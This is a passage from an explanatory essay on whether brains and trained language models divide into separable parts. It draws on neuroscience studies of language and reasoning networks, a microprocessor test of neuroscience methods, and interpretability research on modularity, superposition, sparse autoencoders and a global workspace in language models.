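But patients who lose both abilities are also hard to interpret, because an injury large enough to destroy word meanings often destroys neighbouring tissue. A single clear case of preserved reasoning is therefore stronger evidence than several cases in which language and reasoning failed together. *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* describes a study by Van Mourik and colleagues, who gave nonverbal tests to 17 people with global aphasia. One group had almost normal attention, memory and intelligence. Another did so badly that rehabilitation was impossible. Patients' scores on these tests were unrelated to how well they understood speech, as one would expect if the worst-affected patients had lost something besides language.

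### Demanding reasoning, other minds and physics

Researchers can also locate the brain regions involved in reasoning, but these are much less specialised. John Duncan, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, named them the multiple-demand network because so many kinds of difficult task activate them. They lie mainly in the frontal lobes and, further back, the parietal lobes. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* lists working memory, holding back a response and switching attention among the tasks that engage them.

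The paper also links the network to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which is closely related to the general factor in test scores. People with low fluid intelligence make more errors as a task gains rules, and even rules they know don't currently apply can cause errors. Duncan explains this by proposing that the network selects the operations needed at each stage of a task and keeps the others from interfering.

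Studies of brain injuries partly support this account. According to *Intra- and Inter-individual Variability of Executive Functions*, Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues found that damage to multiple-demand regions was particularly harmful to fluid intelligence. But *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, which compared 227 patients with 165 healthy people on a test of abstract visual puzzles, found that only patients with frontal damage did worse than the healthy group. Damage on the right did more harm than damage on the left. If the whole multiple-demand network were one part with one job, damage to its parietal regions should have lowered scores too.

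In 2003 Rebecca Saxe and Kanwisher reported a more specialised region for thinking about other minds. This area, near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, responded more to stories about a person's false belief than to stories about an out-of-date photograph. Both kinds of story require the reader to keep a false version of the world separate from the true one, but only the false-belief stories involve a mind.

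The evidence for an intuitive physics network is more mixed. In 2016, Jason Fischer, Kanwisher and two colleagues showed people videos of unstable towers of blocks. Some frontal and parietal regions responded more when viewers judged which way a tower would fall than when they compared the colours of its blocks. But these regions overlapped with the multiple-demand network, especially the parts that help plan actions.

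This pattern is awkward for someone who wants to build a mind from parts. Language is fairly separate from other abilities, but the ability to solve new problems, which matters most to a superintelligence, depends on regions involved in nearly every difficult task. Neuroscientists have found where much of this problem solving happens, but they have not divided it into operations that an engineer could copy one at a time.

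### The entangled brain

Some neuroscientists think it is a mistake to look for specialised regions. Pessoa's *The Entangled Brain* (2022) describes the brain as a highly interconnected system that does not decompose neatly. In *Entangled Brains* (2023), a summary on the philosophy site The Brains Blog, he contrasts the brain with a car, whose parts also depend on one another but each have a well-defined function. He thinks a brain region's function depends on which other regions it is working with.

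*The entangled brain*, Pessoa's essay for the magazine Aeon, starts from a list that researchers have hoped to make since the early twentieth century, with one function beside each brain area. Nobody has completed it. Researchers usually assign an area one function at first, then find more as they study it. Pessoa proposes that the real units are coalitions of neurons across several regions, which form and dissolve as needed. Regions A, B and C might handle one situation, and A, C and D a slightly different one. He acknowledges that this is still a minority view.

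Part of his case is that about 60% of the possible pairs of cortical regions in macaque monkeys are directly connected, and that regions without a direct connection can still coordinate through others. But near decomposability, in Simon's sense, depends on how strong the connections are, not on how many exist. Nikola Markov and colleagues measured these pathways in 2014 and found that their strengths ranged over about five orders of magnitude, with most of them moderate or weak. A network in which most regions are connected can therefore still divide fairly well into separate groups.

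*Improving the study of brain-behavior relationships by revisiting basic assumptions* (Westlin, Theriault and colleagues, 2023) questions three assumptions behind most brain imaging: that a mental process has its own set of neurons, that the same neurons produce it every time, and that researchers can study those neurons separately from the rest of the brain and body.

Against the first, they cite an experiment in which people had to tell letters from numbers. With data from 25 trials, the researchers could detect a rise in activity in about 20% of the brain, mostly in visual areas. With 500 trials, the figure was about 72%. When they also stopped assuming that blood flow changes in the same way everywhere, it reached about 96%. The small active areas in a typical brain scan may therefore be only the places where the signal is strong enough to detect in a short experiment.

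Against the second, Westlin and colleagues describe identical twins who both lost nearly all of the amygdala, a structure long associated with fear. Only one has trouble feeling fear and recognising it in others, so the other twin's brain must produce fear in some other way. Evidence from patients with aphasia also calls for caution, because a preserved ability may depend on tissue that took over after the injury.

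For the third, they point to the anterior cingulate cortex, an area deep in the frontal lobe. Similar activity there contributed to attention or to memory, depending on which regions the area was connected with during the task. They accept that researchers who sample enough of the brain may still find localised functions, and they don't conclude that every part of the brain can do every job.

### Choice signals across the mouse brain

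Brain imaging measures blood, which responds slowly, and each measurement combines the activity of huge numbers of neurons. Recording from the neurons themselves avoids both problems, but until recently each laboratory recorded from only a few regions, usually with its own task. The International Brain Laboratory, a group of 12 laboratories, trained 139 mice on the same task and inserted 699 probes across half the brain. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) report 621,733 recorded units, about 76,000 of which they could confidently identify as single neurons. Their main analyses covered 201 regions.

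On each trial a patterned patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. The mice chose correctly 81% of the time. When the patch was invisible, they still chose correctly 59% of the time, which is better than chance, because they had learned that patches tended to appear on one side for dozens of trials at a time.

In the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, the activity of 4% of neurons reflected which way the mouse was about to turn, even after the researchers accounted for what it had seen. These neurons were in the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. Many studies of decisions have looked in the cortex, but some of the strongest signals were in the midbrain and hindbrain. The researchers could detect the wheel's speed in 163 of the 201 regions. In a newer preprint, *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base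 probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) could also reconstruct the licking movements of mice from activity in more than 20 regions.

Signals about the patch itself were much rarer, with only 0.5% of neurons reflecting which side it was on. These signals arrived in the order expected from the classical anatomy of vision. They reached the visual part of the thalamus after about 34 milliseconds, the primary visual cortex after 42, two further visual areas after 57 and 78, and parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after 100 to 120. The same mice therefore showed something like a chain of specialised stages for seeing and a widespread pattern of activity for choosing.

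Meshulam and colleagues conclude that the results rule out a model in which only a few systems produce the behaviour. This conclusion goes a little beyond what recordings can show. The team did not switch any region off, and they note that earlier researchers who silenced regions that seemed to be involved in decisions sometimes found little effect on behaviour. Some of the regions with choice signals may help make the choice, while others may prepare the body to carry it out or only receive information about it, and the recordings cannot show which regions do which.

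### How far the two accounts conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from counting different things. Fedorenko's method finds places that respond more to sentences than to made-up words, so any activity that the two tasks share cancels out. The letters-and-numbers experiment counted every place where activity reliably changed. Most of the brain can become slightly more active during a task while only a small part of it distinguishes that task from a similar one. An area can also be active during a task without being needed for it, as when drawings activated the language areas of healthy people but S.A. and P.R. understood them without those areas.

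The two sides also agree that single regions are often the wrong unit of analysis. The language areas, for example, form a network across the frontal and temporal lobes. *The embodied brain* adds that researchers can analyse networks without assuming that each region has one function. If a region does several jobs in several networks, that is evidence against a list that matches each area to one function, but it doesn't mean that the brain has no parts.

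Researchers still disagree about whether the networks are stable. If Pessoa is right, even the networks are temporary, and a map made during one set of tasks should fail on another. The language areas are hard to explain on his account, because they stayed quiet during several different tasks. The anterior cingulate cortex and the multiple-demand network fit it better. Each side could be right about different regions, in which case the brain is nearly decomposable in some places and much less so in others.

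To settle the question, researchers would have to know which signals cause which. In *Unraveling the entangled brain*, a commentary on Pessoa's work, Druckmann and Rust argue that this will take new theoretical frameworks for separating causes in complex systems. Neuroscientists usually can't check whether their present methods find the right parts, because nobody knows the correct answer for a brain.

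### A test on a machine with known parts

We know how a computer chip divides into parts with separate jobs. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, in Atari's early game console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, and used the resulting wiring diagram to build a simulation accurate enough to run games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor at once and disable any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with the neurons in a brain.

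The chip's designers gave it separate parts. One circuit fetches an instruction from memory, another decodes it, small stores called registers hold the numbers, and an arithmetic unit combines them. Electrical engineering students learn how each part works. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods would lead to the description those students learn.

The researchers disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Losing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, and these included transistors that only one game needed. A neurologist would recognise this as a double dissociation, because one injury stops *Donkey Kong* but spares *Space Invaders*,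 and another does the reverse.

But the chip has no part for *Donkey Kong*. The transistors belong to circuits that do simple jobs, such as adding two digits, and a game fails alone when it is the only one that uses the damaged circuit. Jonas and Kording thought the results would probably not hold for a fourth game.

Their other methods did better in places:

| Method | What it recovered | What it missed or got wrong |
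|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Groups that store data, invert signals or control registers | How the groups work together to run a program |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A strong match for a few transistors | The matching transistors it picked out had no direct role in setting brightness |
| Using one area's past activity to predict another's | The registers influence the accumulator, which holds results | In *Pitfall*, the accumulator's influence on the registers |
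| Reducing all activity to six patterns over time | The clock signal, and the signal for reading or writing memory | What the chip does with the data |

Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods revealed real structure but fell well short of explaining how the chip processes information. More data would not have helped, because they already had all of it. The complete wiring diagram was enough to simulate the chip but not to explain how it works, a difference that matters for proposals to emulate a brain.

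Jonas and Kording discuss the limits of the comparison. Neurons are far more complicated than transistors, and evolution doesn't work like a design team. They tested only the start of three games, and they thought that disabling transistors would have told them more if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. Fedorenko and her colleagues try something similar by comparing sentences with made-up words. A stroke also destroys a large piece of tissue rather than one cell, and damaging a large piece of a chip might reveal a rough division of labour. The evidence for the language network is stronger than the evidence for a "*Donkey Kong* transistor", since scans and injuries both support it and it stays selective for language across many tasks.

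Even so, the experiment weakens arguments on both sides. The chip has clearly separate parts that the methods mostly failed to describe, so widespread activity in a mouse's brain is poor evidence that the brain has no parts. And the *Donkey Kong* transistors show that damaging a part can disrupt one behavior selectively without revealing what the part does.

Jonas and Kording suggest that one standard for understanding a brain region is being able to describe its inputs, its outputs and what happens in between well enough to replace it with an artificial component. Designers of artificial hearts had a description of that kind, starting with how much blood the heart must pump. Neuroscientists can locate the language network and say which abilities survive without it, but they cannot yet describe it well enough to build a replacement. Developers produced language models, the machines that now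 come closest to doing its job, by training them on text, and researchers are looking inside these models for a similar division into parts with separate jobs.

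## Do trained AI systems contain separable parts?

A language model begins training with no division of labour. It has dozens of layers, each with thousands of artificial neurons, simple units that add up numbers from earlier units and pass on a result. The strengths of the connections between them start out random. Training measures how well the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, then adjusts every connection slightly to improve the prediction. Nobody assigns some neurons to grammar and others to arithmetic, so if separate parts appear, something about the task of predicting text must favour them.

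### Why training might produce parts, and why it might not

One reason to expect separable parts is that different tasks could interfere with each other if they shared the same neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel. The model may have to follow the grammar, work out which suspects the clues rule out, guess at motives, and judge whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons did all of this at once, the signals could get mixed up. Training would also be harder, because an adjustment that improved arithmetic, for example, would disturb other abilities that used the same neurons.

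On the other hand, training rewards only good predictions, so it doesn't favour a network with separable parts over a tangled one that predicts equally well. Text also refers to far more things than a model has neurons, which favours using the same neuron to represent several things.

Brains also specialise to save energy, because active neurons use a lot of it and specialisation lets most neurons stay quiet during any one task. Han and colleagues point out that training doesn't penalise activity in a language model in this way. If specialised parts still appear in language models, saving energy can't be the only reason for them.

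Earlier studies of smaller networks had mixed results. In 2022 Dobs and colleagues found that a network trained to recognise both faces and objects had split into two largely separate networks. In 2019 Yang and colleagues trained networks on 20 simple tasks and found clusters of specialised neurons in only some of them, depending on the type of neuron they used.

### Forty-six tasks in six language models

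Han, Fedorenko (whose scans helped to identify the brain's language network) and their colleagues tested whether language models use separate parts for different kinds of task, as the brain seems to. They ran six models, with 24 billion to 123 billion connection strengths each, on 46 tasks in four domains: eight in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine in physical reasoning and nine in social reasoning.

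Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two problems by how strongly a small change in that activity would affect the model's preference for the right answer. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 on the first problem and 1 on the second, and each unit of activity adds 0.4 to the model's preference for 101 over 102. The neuron's score is then 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. A neuron whose activity differs between the problems but has no effect on the answer scores zero.

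For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which was between about 1,300 and 2,500 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks' sets by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains.

For sets of equal size, these figures mean that tasks in the same domain share roughly 23% of their top neurons and tasks in different domains roughly 6%. Two sets picked at random would share about 0.1%. So tasks in different domains share far more top neurons than chance would produce, though even tasks in the same domain have mostly different ones.

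The team tested whether the neurons mattered with an ablation experiment, which disables part of a network to see which abilities get worse. They disrupted the top neurons for one task while the model did another, giving each neuron the activity it would have had on the other problem in the pair. Across all 2,070 combinations, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't.

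| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain (points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The pattern appeared in all six models, though the difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The team also asked one model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they silenced its language neurons, the model answered in broken English but got the physics broadly right. It wrote grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong when they silenced its physical-reasoning neurons instead.

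This is better evidence than the *Donkey Kong* transistors, because Han and colleagues measured damage only on tasks they had not used to choose the neurons. Disrupting neurons found with one kind of arithmetic problem also impaired performance on other kinds, so the neurons must do something used in several tasks, though the experiment doesn't show what.

### Could the wording of the tasks explain the result?

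Problems about physics mention objects and problems about feelings mention people, so the four groups might reflect vocabulary rather than reasoning. To check this, the team ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. GPT-2 could do the language tasks but usually gave the same answer to both problems in a reasoning pair. It got both right only 3 to 9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning.

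Wording alone therefore doesn't produce the four groups. But the six main models are roughly 200 to 1,000 times larger than GPT-2, which barely distinguishes the two problems and so gives the method little to measure. Finding out whether parts emerge as reasoning improves would require testing models of intermediate ability.

A program that sorted the tasks into four groups by shared neurons nearly reproduced the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the team compared the text of the tasks instead, the best measure of similarity scored 0.39. This partly answers the objection that the researchers had sorted the tasks in advance. But they still picked tasks from four domains and asked for four groups, and many of the tasks have never been tested on people in a scanner. Nobody knows how the model would divide if the tasks had come from somewhere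 else.

### How much of the network is specialised?

The separation is clearest among the few neurons with the highest scores. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, a ratio of 1.4, down from more than four. Some of that drop is inevitable because larger sets overlap more by chance, but ablation showed a similar trend. In one model, disrupting the top 5% lowered performance by 43 points within a domain and about 17 outside it.

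The scores are also approximate. They are calculated as if doubling the change in a neuron's activity doubled the effect, which is often untrue for large changes. If two neurons can each do the same job alone, changing only one may barely affect the answer, so the method could miss both.

The size of the loss also depends on how the team disrupted the neurons. Giving a neuron its activity from the other problem pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. When the researchers instead set the neurons to zero in one model, the loss within formal reasoning was 6.2 points instead of 32.9, and the loss within physical reasoning was 3.7 instead of 14.9. Losses within a domain were still larger than losses outside it. A stroke silences tissue without feeding it misleading signals, so the smaller figures are the fairer comparison with patients who have lost an ability.

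Han and colleagues suggest that modularity may be a general principle of intelligent systems, since brains and language models became modular by different routes. Biologists reason similarly about wings, which evolved separately in bats and birds. The argument is weaker for language models because they learn from text that people wrote. They may have inherited some of their divisions from that text, where sums, stories and instructions often appear in different places.

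### Parts without specialised neurons

A network can also have parts when no neuron is specialised. Suppose two neurons carry two signals, *a* for the motion of some dots on a screen and *b* for their colour, and each neuron mixes the two:

- neuron 1 = 0.8*a* − 0.6*b*
- neuron 2 = 0.6*a* + 0.8*b*

If *a* is 5 and *b* is 10, neuron 1 has activity −2 and neuron 2 has activity 11. Someone recording from either one would find that it responds to both motion and colour. Silencing neuron 1 would damage both signals, so ablating single neurons would suggest that the network has no parts.

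But the two signals are easy to recover:

- *a* = 0.8 × neuron 1 + 0.6 × neuron 2 = −1.6 + 6.6 = 5
- *b* = −0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2 = 1.2 + 8.8 = 10

The activity of the two neurons can be plotted as a point on a graph with one axis for each neuron. The recovery formulas rotate the axes by about 37 degrees, so that one lines up with motion and the other with colour. To remove motion alone, an experimenter sets *a* to zero and rotates back. Neuron 1 then has an activity of −6 and neuron 2 an activity of 8, and the colour signal is still 10.

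With hundreds of neurons, each part can occupy several directions, which together form a subspace. A rotation can separate subspaces only if they are at right angles to each other. Otherwise, the experimenter needs a general linear map, which can also stretch or skew the axes.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for such parts. They trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 simple tasks from Yang's study, then compared two tasks that have little in common. One required the network to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other required it to identify the stronger of two stimuli.

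For each way of dividing the network, they removed one part at a time and measured how much accuracy fell on both tasks. Their score is the smaller of the two losses on a part's own task minus the larger of the two losses on the other task, or zero if the result is negative. A high score therefore requires a double dissociation, in which removing each part hurts its own task much more than the other. For example, if removing each part lowered accuracy by 50 points on its own task and 10 points on the other, the score would be 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

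They tested two types of neuron. A softplus neuron's output never falls below zero, so it can stay near zero during a task that doesn't need the neuron. A tanh neuron's output varies between −1 and 1.

| How the researchers divided the network | Softplus neurons | Tanh neurons |
|---|---|---|
| By neuron | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By subspace, using a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| By subspace, using a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

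Yang and colleagues found no specialised clusters in tanh networks. Saha and colleagues confirmed that dividing these networks by neuron doesn't work. Even the best assignment of neurons their search found reached only 0.08. The two tasks nevertheless depended on partly separate subspaces.

### Can a flexible enough method find parts in anything?

A general linear map has so many adjustable numbers that it might create a division where none exists. Saha and colleagues tested this on ten networks trained to judge either the motion or the colour of a display. A rotation failed to separate the two judgments, but a general linear map scored 0.26 on average. Random maps with the same amount of stretching scored about 0.001, and maps fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.01, so the method needs some real structure to find a division.

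It also failed when two tasks shared most of their work. Comparing two stimuli and comparing them after a delay require nearly the same computation, and the best score for separating those tasks was 0.05. Another overlapping pair did no better. Of the three pairs from Yang's tasks, only one separated, and the researchers had chosen it because its tasks had no computation in common. That success is limited evidence that general reasoning can be divided, since general reasoning may be more like the overlapping pairs, as the brain's multiple-demand network suggests.

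Saha and colleagues extended the idea to small language models by looking for separate subspaces for syntax and meaning. They checked whether sentences with the same grammatical pattern were close together in one subspace and sentences with the same meaning were close together in the other, but they didn't disable any part of the model. In Pythia 410M, on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation), the score for syntax rose from 0.33 when they divided the model by neuron to 0.94 when they used a general linear map. The score for meaning rose from 0.16 to 0.66.

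These results show where information is, which isn't always where the model uses it. In each of the motion-and-colour networks, the researchers found a single direction that predicted the strength of the motion well, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing the syntax and meaning subspaces could also have little effect.

This work is compatible with Han and colleagues' finding of specialised neurons, because they compared broad domains and their language tasks included both grammar and word meaning. Syntax and meaning are finer divisions within language, and their neurons may overlap much more.

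### More features than neurons

The two-neuron example had one direction for each signal, but language models probably have to represent many more features than they have neurons. These features include grammatical categories, cities, people and kinds of computer bug. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used small networks to show how features can share neurons, an arrangement called superposition.

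Two neurons can represent only two features along directions at right angles, but they can represent three if the directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, measuring along either of the other two directions gives −0.5. Later neurons can ignore this if they treat negative values as zero. When two features are active together, both at strength 1, each measures only 0.5, so the arrangement works best for features that rarely occur together.

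No rotation can give each of the three features its own axis. Completely removing one feature's direction also weakens each of the others by a quarter. A network built this way is at best nearly decomposable, and how cleanly it divides depends on which features tend to appear together.

Researchers look for such features with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that learn a long list of directions and are trained to rebuild the model's activity at each moment from a small number of them. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used one to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The rebuilt activity left up to 35% of the variation in the original unexplained. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

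What autoencoders miss affects how well a model works. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the activity in one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Later that year, Engels and colleagues found that a simple formula applied to the original activity could predict about half of what autoencoders miss. This suggests that the missing part is partly structure rather than just noise.

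Results like these have made some researchers doubt that anyone will fully reverse-engineer a large model. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and it scaled back its work on autoencoders. By the end of that year the team had shifted from complete reverse engineering to partial explanations that help with particular safety problems.

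Even the successful divisions leave out some of the activity a network depends on. When Saha and colleagues removed everything outside the motion and colour subspaces, accuracy on both judgments fell from 87% to 72%.

### A shared workspace

Separate parts are of little use if they can't exchange results. In the 1980s the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain has many specialised, unconscious processors and a global workspace that shares a small amount of information with all of them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the distinction by comparing breathing and posture, which the brain usually controls without our noticing, with a deliberate plan to go shopping, which we can describe and reason about.

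Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's own models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they found the direction of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts so that each direction would represent a general readiness to mention something, rather than the token's role in one sentence. Only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at any moment, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

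In one experiment, the researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. The words it wrote had nothing to do with arithmetic, but the directions for "nine" and then "seven" became active in successive layers.

In another experiment, researchers asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced its choice with a different one, such as soccer with rugby. They split the activity representing each concept into the part inside the workspace, about 6 or 7% of the total, and the part outside. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part adjusted to the same strength.

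*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, describes an experiment that separates the workspace from more routine processing. While Claude was reading a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When they asked for the country's currency before the euro, Claude answered "franc" instead of "peseta". When it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish, so the knowledge that guided its writing was somewhere the swap didn't reach.

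This division cuts across the four domains that Han and colleagues studied, because it separates flexible reasoning on any subject from the routine work of producing text. The workspace has no neurons of its own, since its directions involve neurons that also do other work. It is also not a subspace like those Saha and colleagues looked for, because the token directions outnumber the dimensions of the model's activity and may together cover all of it. The workspace is distinctive because only a few of these directions are active at once.

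The method finds only concepts that the model can express as a single token, so it may miss part of the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the rest of the model consists of self-contained modules. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, in the same commentary, think this weakens the comparison with Baars's theory, because it is unclear what a workspace would connect if there were no separate processors.

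### From finding parts to building with them

These experiments somewhat support the argument from parts. Language models are at least partly decomposable, though a part doesn't have to correspond to a specific set of neurons. Engineers may therefore be able to repair or improve one ability without greatly disturbing the rest.

To build a system from parts, an engineer would need to finish the parts before joining them, as Hora, the watchmaker in Simon's parable, did with his subassemblies. The parts of a language model developed together, as training adjusted every connection to suit the rest of the network. Each part receives signals in whatever form the surrounding layers produce. If removing a part damages one ability, that doesn't show that the part would work anywhere else, or that anyone could have made it separately.

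Engineers can impose some divisions from the start. Han and colleagues cite a 2026 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues, who trained a model with separate modules meant to specialise like brain networks. The model reasoned as well as before and was easier to interpret and steer. The engineers chose each module's job, but the modules still had to learn how to do those jobs through training.

Developers have also joined parts trained separately. Some systems that answer questions about pictures combine existing image-recognition and language models. Developers train a small layer that converts the image model's output into a form the language model can use, sometimes without changing either model. This is fairly easy with images because the image model can finish before the language model starts. But reasoning about a crime in a novel may require physical, social and logical judgments to affect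 one another at every step. Researchers could test whether those abilities can also be built separately by training a physical-reasoning part on its own, then checking whether a similarly small layer is enough to let a model that reasons badly about physics use it.

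## Must engineers understand intelligence to build it?

Engineers could produce an intelligent machine in at least three ways: design it part by part, train it, or copy a brain. Of these, only design requires them to understand how intelligence works, because they have to know how to do each part of the job before they start. Training requires a way to score the machine's results and a method for improving the score. Copying requires knowing which details of the brain matter, so that the copy thinks as well as the original.

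### Design, part by part

For about thirty years after the Dartmouth proposal, many AI researchers tried to design intelligence directly. In 1956 Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. The program worked backwards from a theorem and used rules of thumb to choose which steps to try.

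In the 1970s, the builders of expert systems began interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if-then rules. MYCIN, developed at Stanford, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. In a 1979 test, outside specialists who didn't know where each recommendation came from approved 65% of MYCIN's recommendations. None of the five Stanford faculty members in the test had an approval rate above 62.5%. But MYCIN had no rules about anything beyond treating infections. John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth proposers, pointed out that it would recommend only two weeks of tetracycline for a patient with cholera, who would probably die long before the course ended.

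Douglas Lenat thought the missing ingredient was common sense, and in 1984 he started a project called Cyc to write it down. Over more than three decades, his staff entered about 25 million rules and facts. Lenat hoped Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. Some businesses have used it, but it never reached that point.

John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began work on Soar in the early 1980s. It is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of mechanisms for memory, choice and learning intended for any task. When Soar's rules don't settle what to do next, it treats the choice as a new problem, solves it, and stores the answer as a new rule. In 1997 Soar programs flew hundreds of simulated sorties in a US military exercise, after their programmers had written more than 5,000 rules about flying and air combat.

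These systems did well where specialists could explain how they did their jobs. Nobody can explain in the same way how they recognise a face, so engineers had no rules to collect for that task. Large sets of rules were also hard to maintain. The computer maker DEC saved millions of dollars a year with XCON, an expert system that worked out which components each order needed, but its programmers had to keep revising thousands of rules as the products changed.

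### A new case for built-in modules

Some researchers still want to design the main parts. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called ReSynth with three separate modules: an Intellect that reasons, an Identity that supplies goals and directs attention, and a Memory. Current models mix these functions in the same connection strengths, so teaching a network something new can erase something it learned earlier.

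Their main complaint is that current models lack systematicity, the property that lets a person who can think that John loves Mary also think that Mary loves John. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that nothing about a neural network guarantees this. Kenneth Aizawa later showed that nothing about a rule-based system guarantees it either, since a programmer could write one that produces "John loves Mary" and never "Mary loves John". He compared the usual repairs to Ptolemy's astronomy, which needed a special rule to explain why Mercury and Venus always appear near the Sun. In Copernicus's system, this follows from their orbits being smaller than Earth's.

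Eponon and colleagues want systematicity to follow from the design in the same way. Their Intellect has two operations. Decomposition finds the constraints that something, such as a sentence, satisfies. Recomposition generates everything that satisfies those constraints, including things that are new to it. From "John loves Mary", decomposition might find the pattern *name, verb, name*, and recomposition would then produce "Mary loves John".

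But this works only if decomposition finds the right constraints. If it also yields the constraint that the lover must be John, recomposition will produce "John loves Jane" but not "Mary loves John", unless some mechanism removes that constraint. The proposal assumes an operation that finds useful constraints in anything, which is most of what intelligence would have to do. So far ReSynth is a conceptual framework with no working system to test.

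The evidence against trained models is also out of date. Eponon and colleagues cite SCAN, a 2018 test on which networks failed to combine familiar commands in new ways. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who had devised SCAN, reported that a standard network trained on a suitable series of tasks could combine instructions about as systematically as people do. They had changed the training but not the architecture. Eponon and colleagues also cite large models' difficulty with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. By 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had verified that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the original version.

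### What engineers specify when they train a model

A machine with only one adjustable number, *w*, can illustrate training. It multiplies its input by *w*, and the engineer wants it to learn to double its input. The engineer gives it one example, the input 3 with the right answer 6.

1. Suppose *w* starts at 0.5. The machine outputs 1.5, which is 4.5 too low. The squared error is 20.25.
2. Calculus gives the slope of the squared error, which is how fast it would change as *w* increased: 2 × (1.5 − 6) × 3 = −27. The minus sign means that a larger *w* would reduce the error.
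3. The engineer has chosen to move *w* by 0.05 times the slope, in the direction that reduces the error. The new *w* is 0.5 + 1.35 = 1.85, and the machine outputs 5.55.
4. Repeating the calculation moves *w* to 1.985, and further repetitions bring it as close to 2 as anyone could want.

The engineer never entered the rule "multiply by 2". A language model has billions of adjustable numbers instead of one, but engineers specify the same four things:

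| What engineers specify | In the doubling machine | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Multiply the input by *w* | Dozens of layers of artificial neurons and the pattern of connections between them |
| Data | One pair, 3 and 6 | Trillions of words of text, then worked problems and examples of good answers |
| Objective | A small squared error | Accurate prediction of the next token, then high scores from people or automatic checks |
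| Optimiser | Move *w* by 0.05 times the slope | A more elaborate rule of the same kind |

Training finds the rest. Anyone can look at *w* in the doubling machine and see what it has learned, but the engineers of a language model get billions of unlabeled numbers, which researchers then have to search for any separate parts.

Training still requires the engineer to understand learning in general. The engineer above had to know how to measure an error and which way and how far to move *w*, but didn't need to know how people double numbers. With a step of 0.2 times the slope instead of 0.05, *w* would have jumped from 0.5 to 5.9 and then moved further from 2 at every step.

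### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

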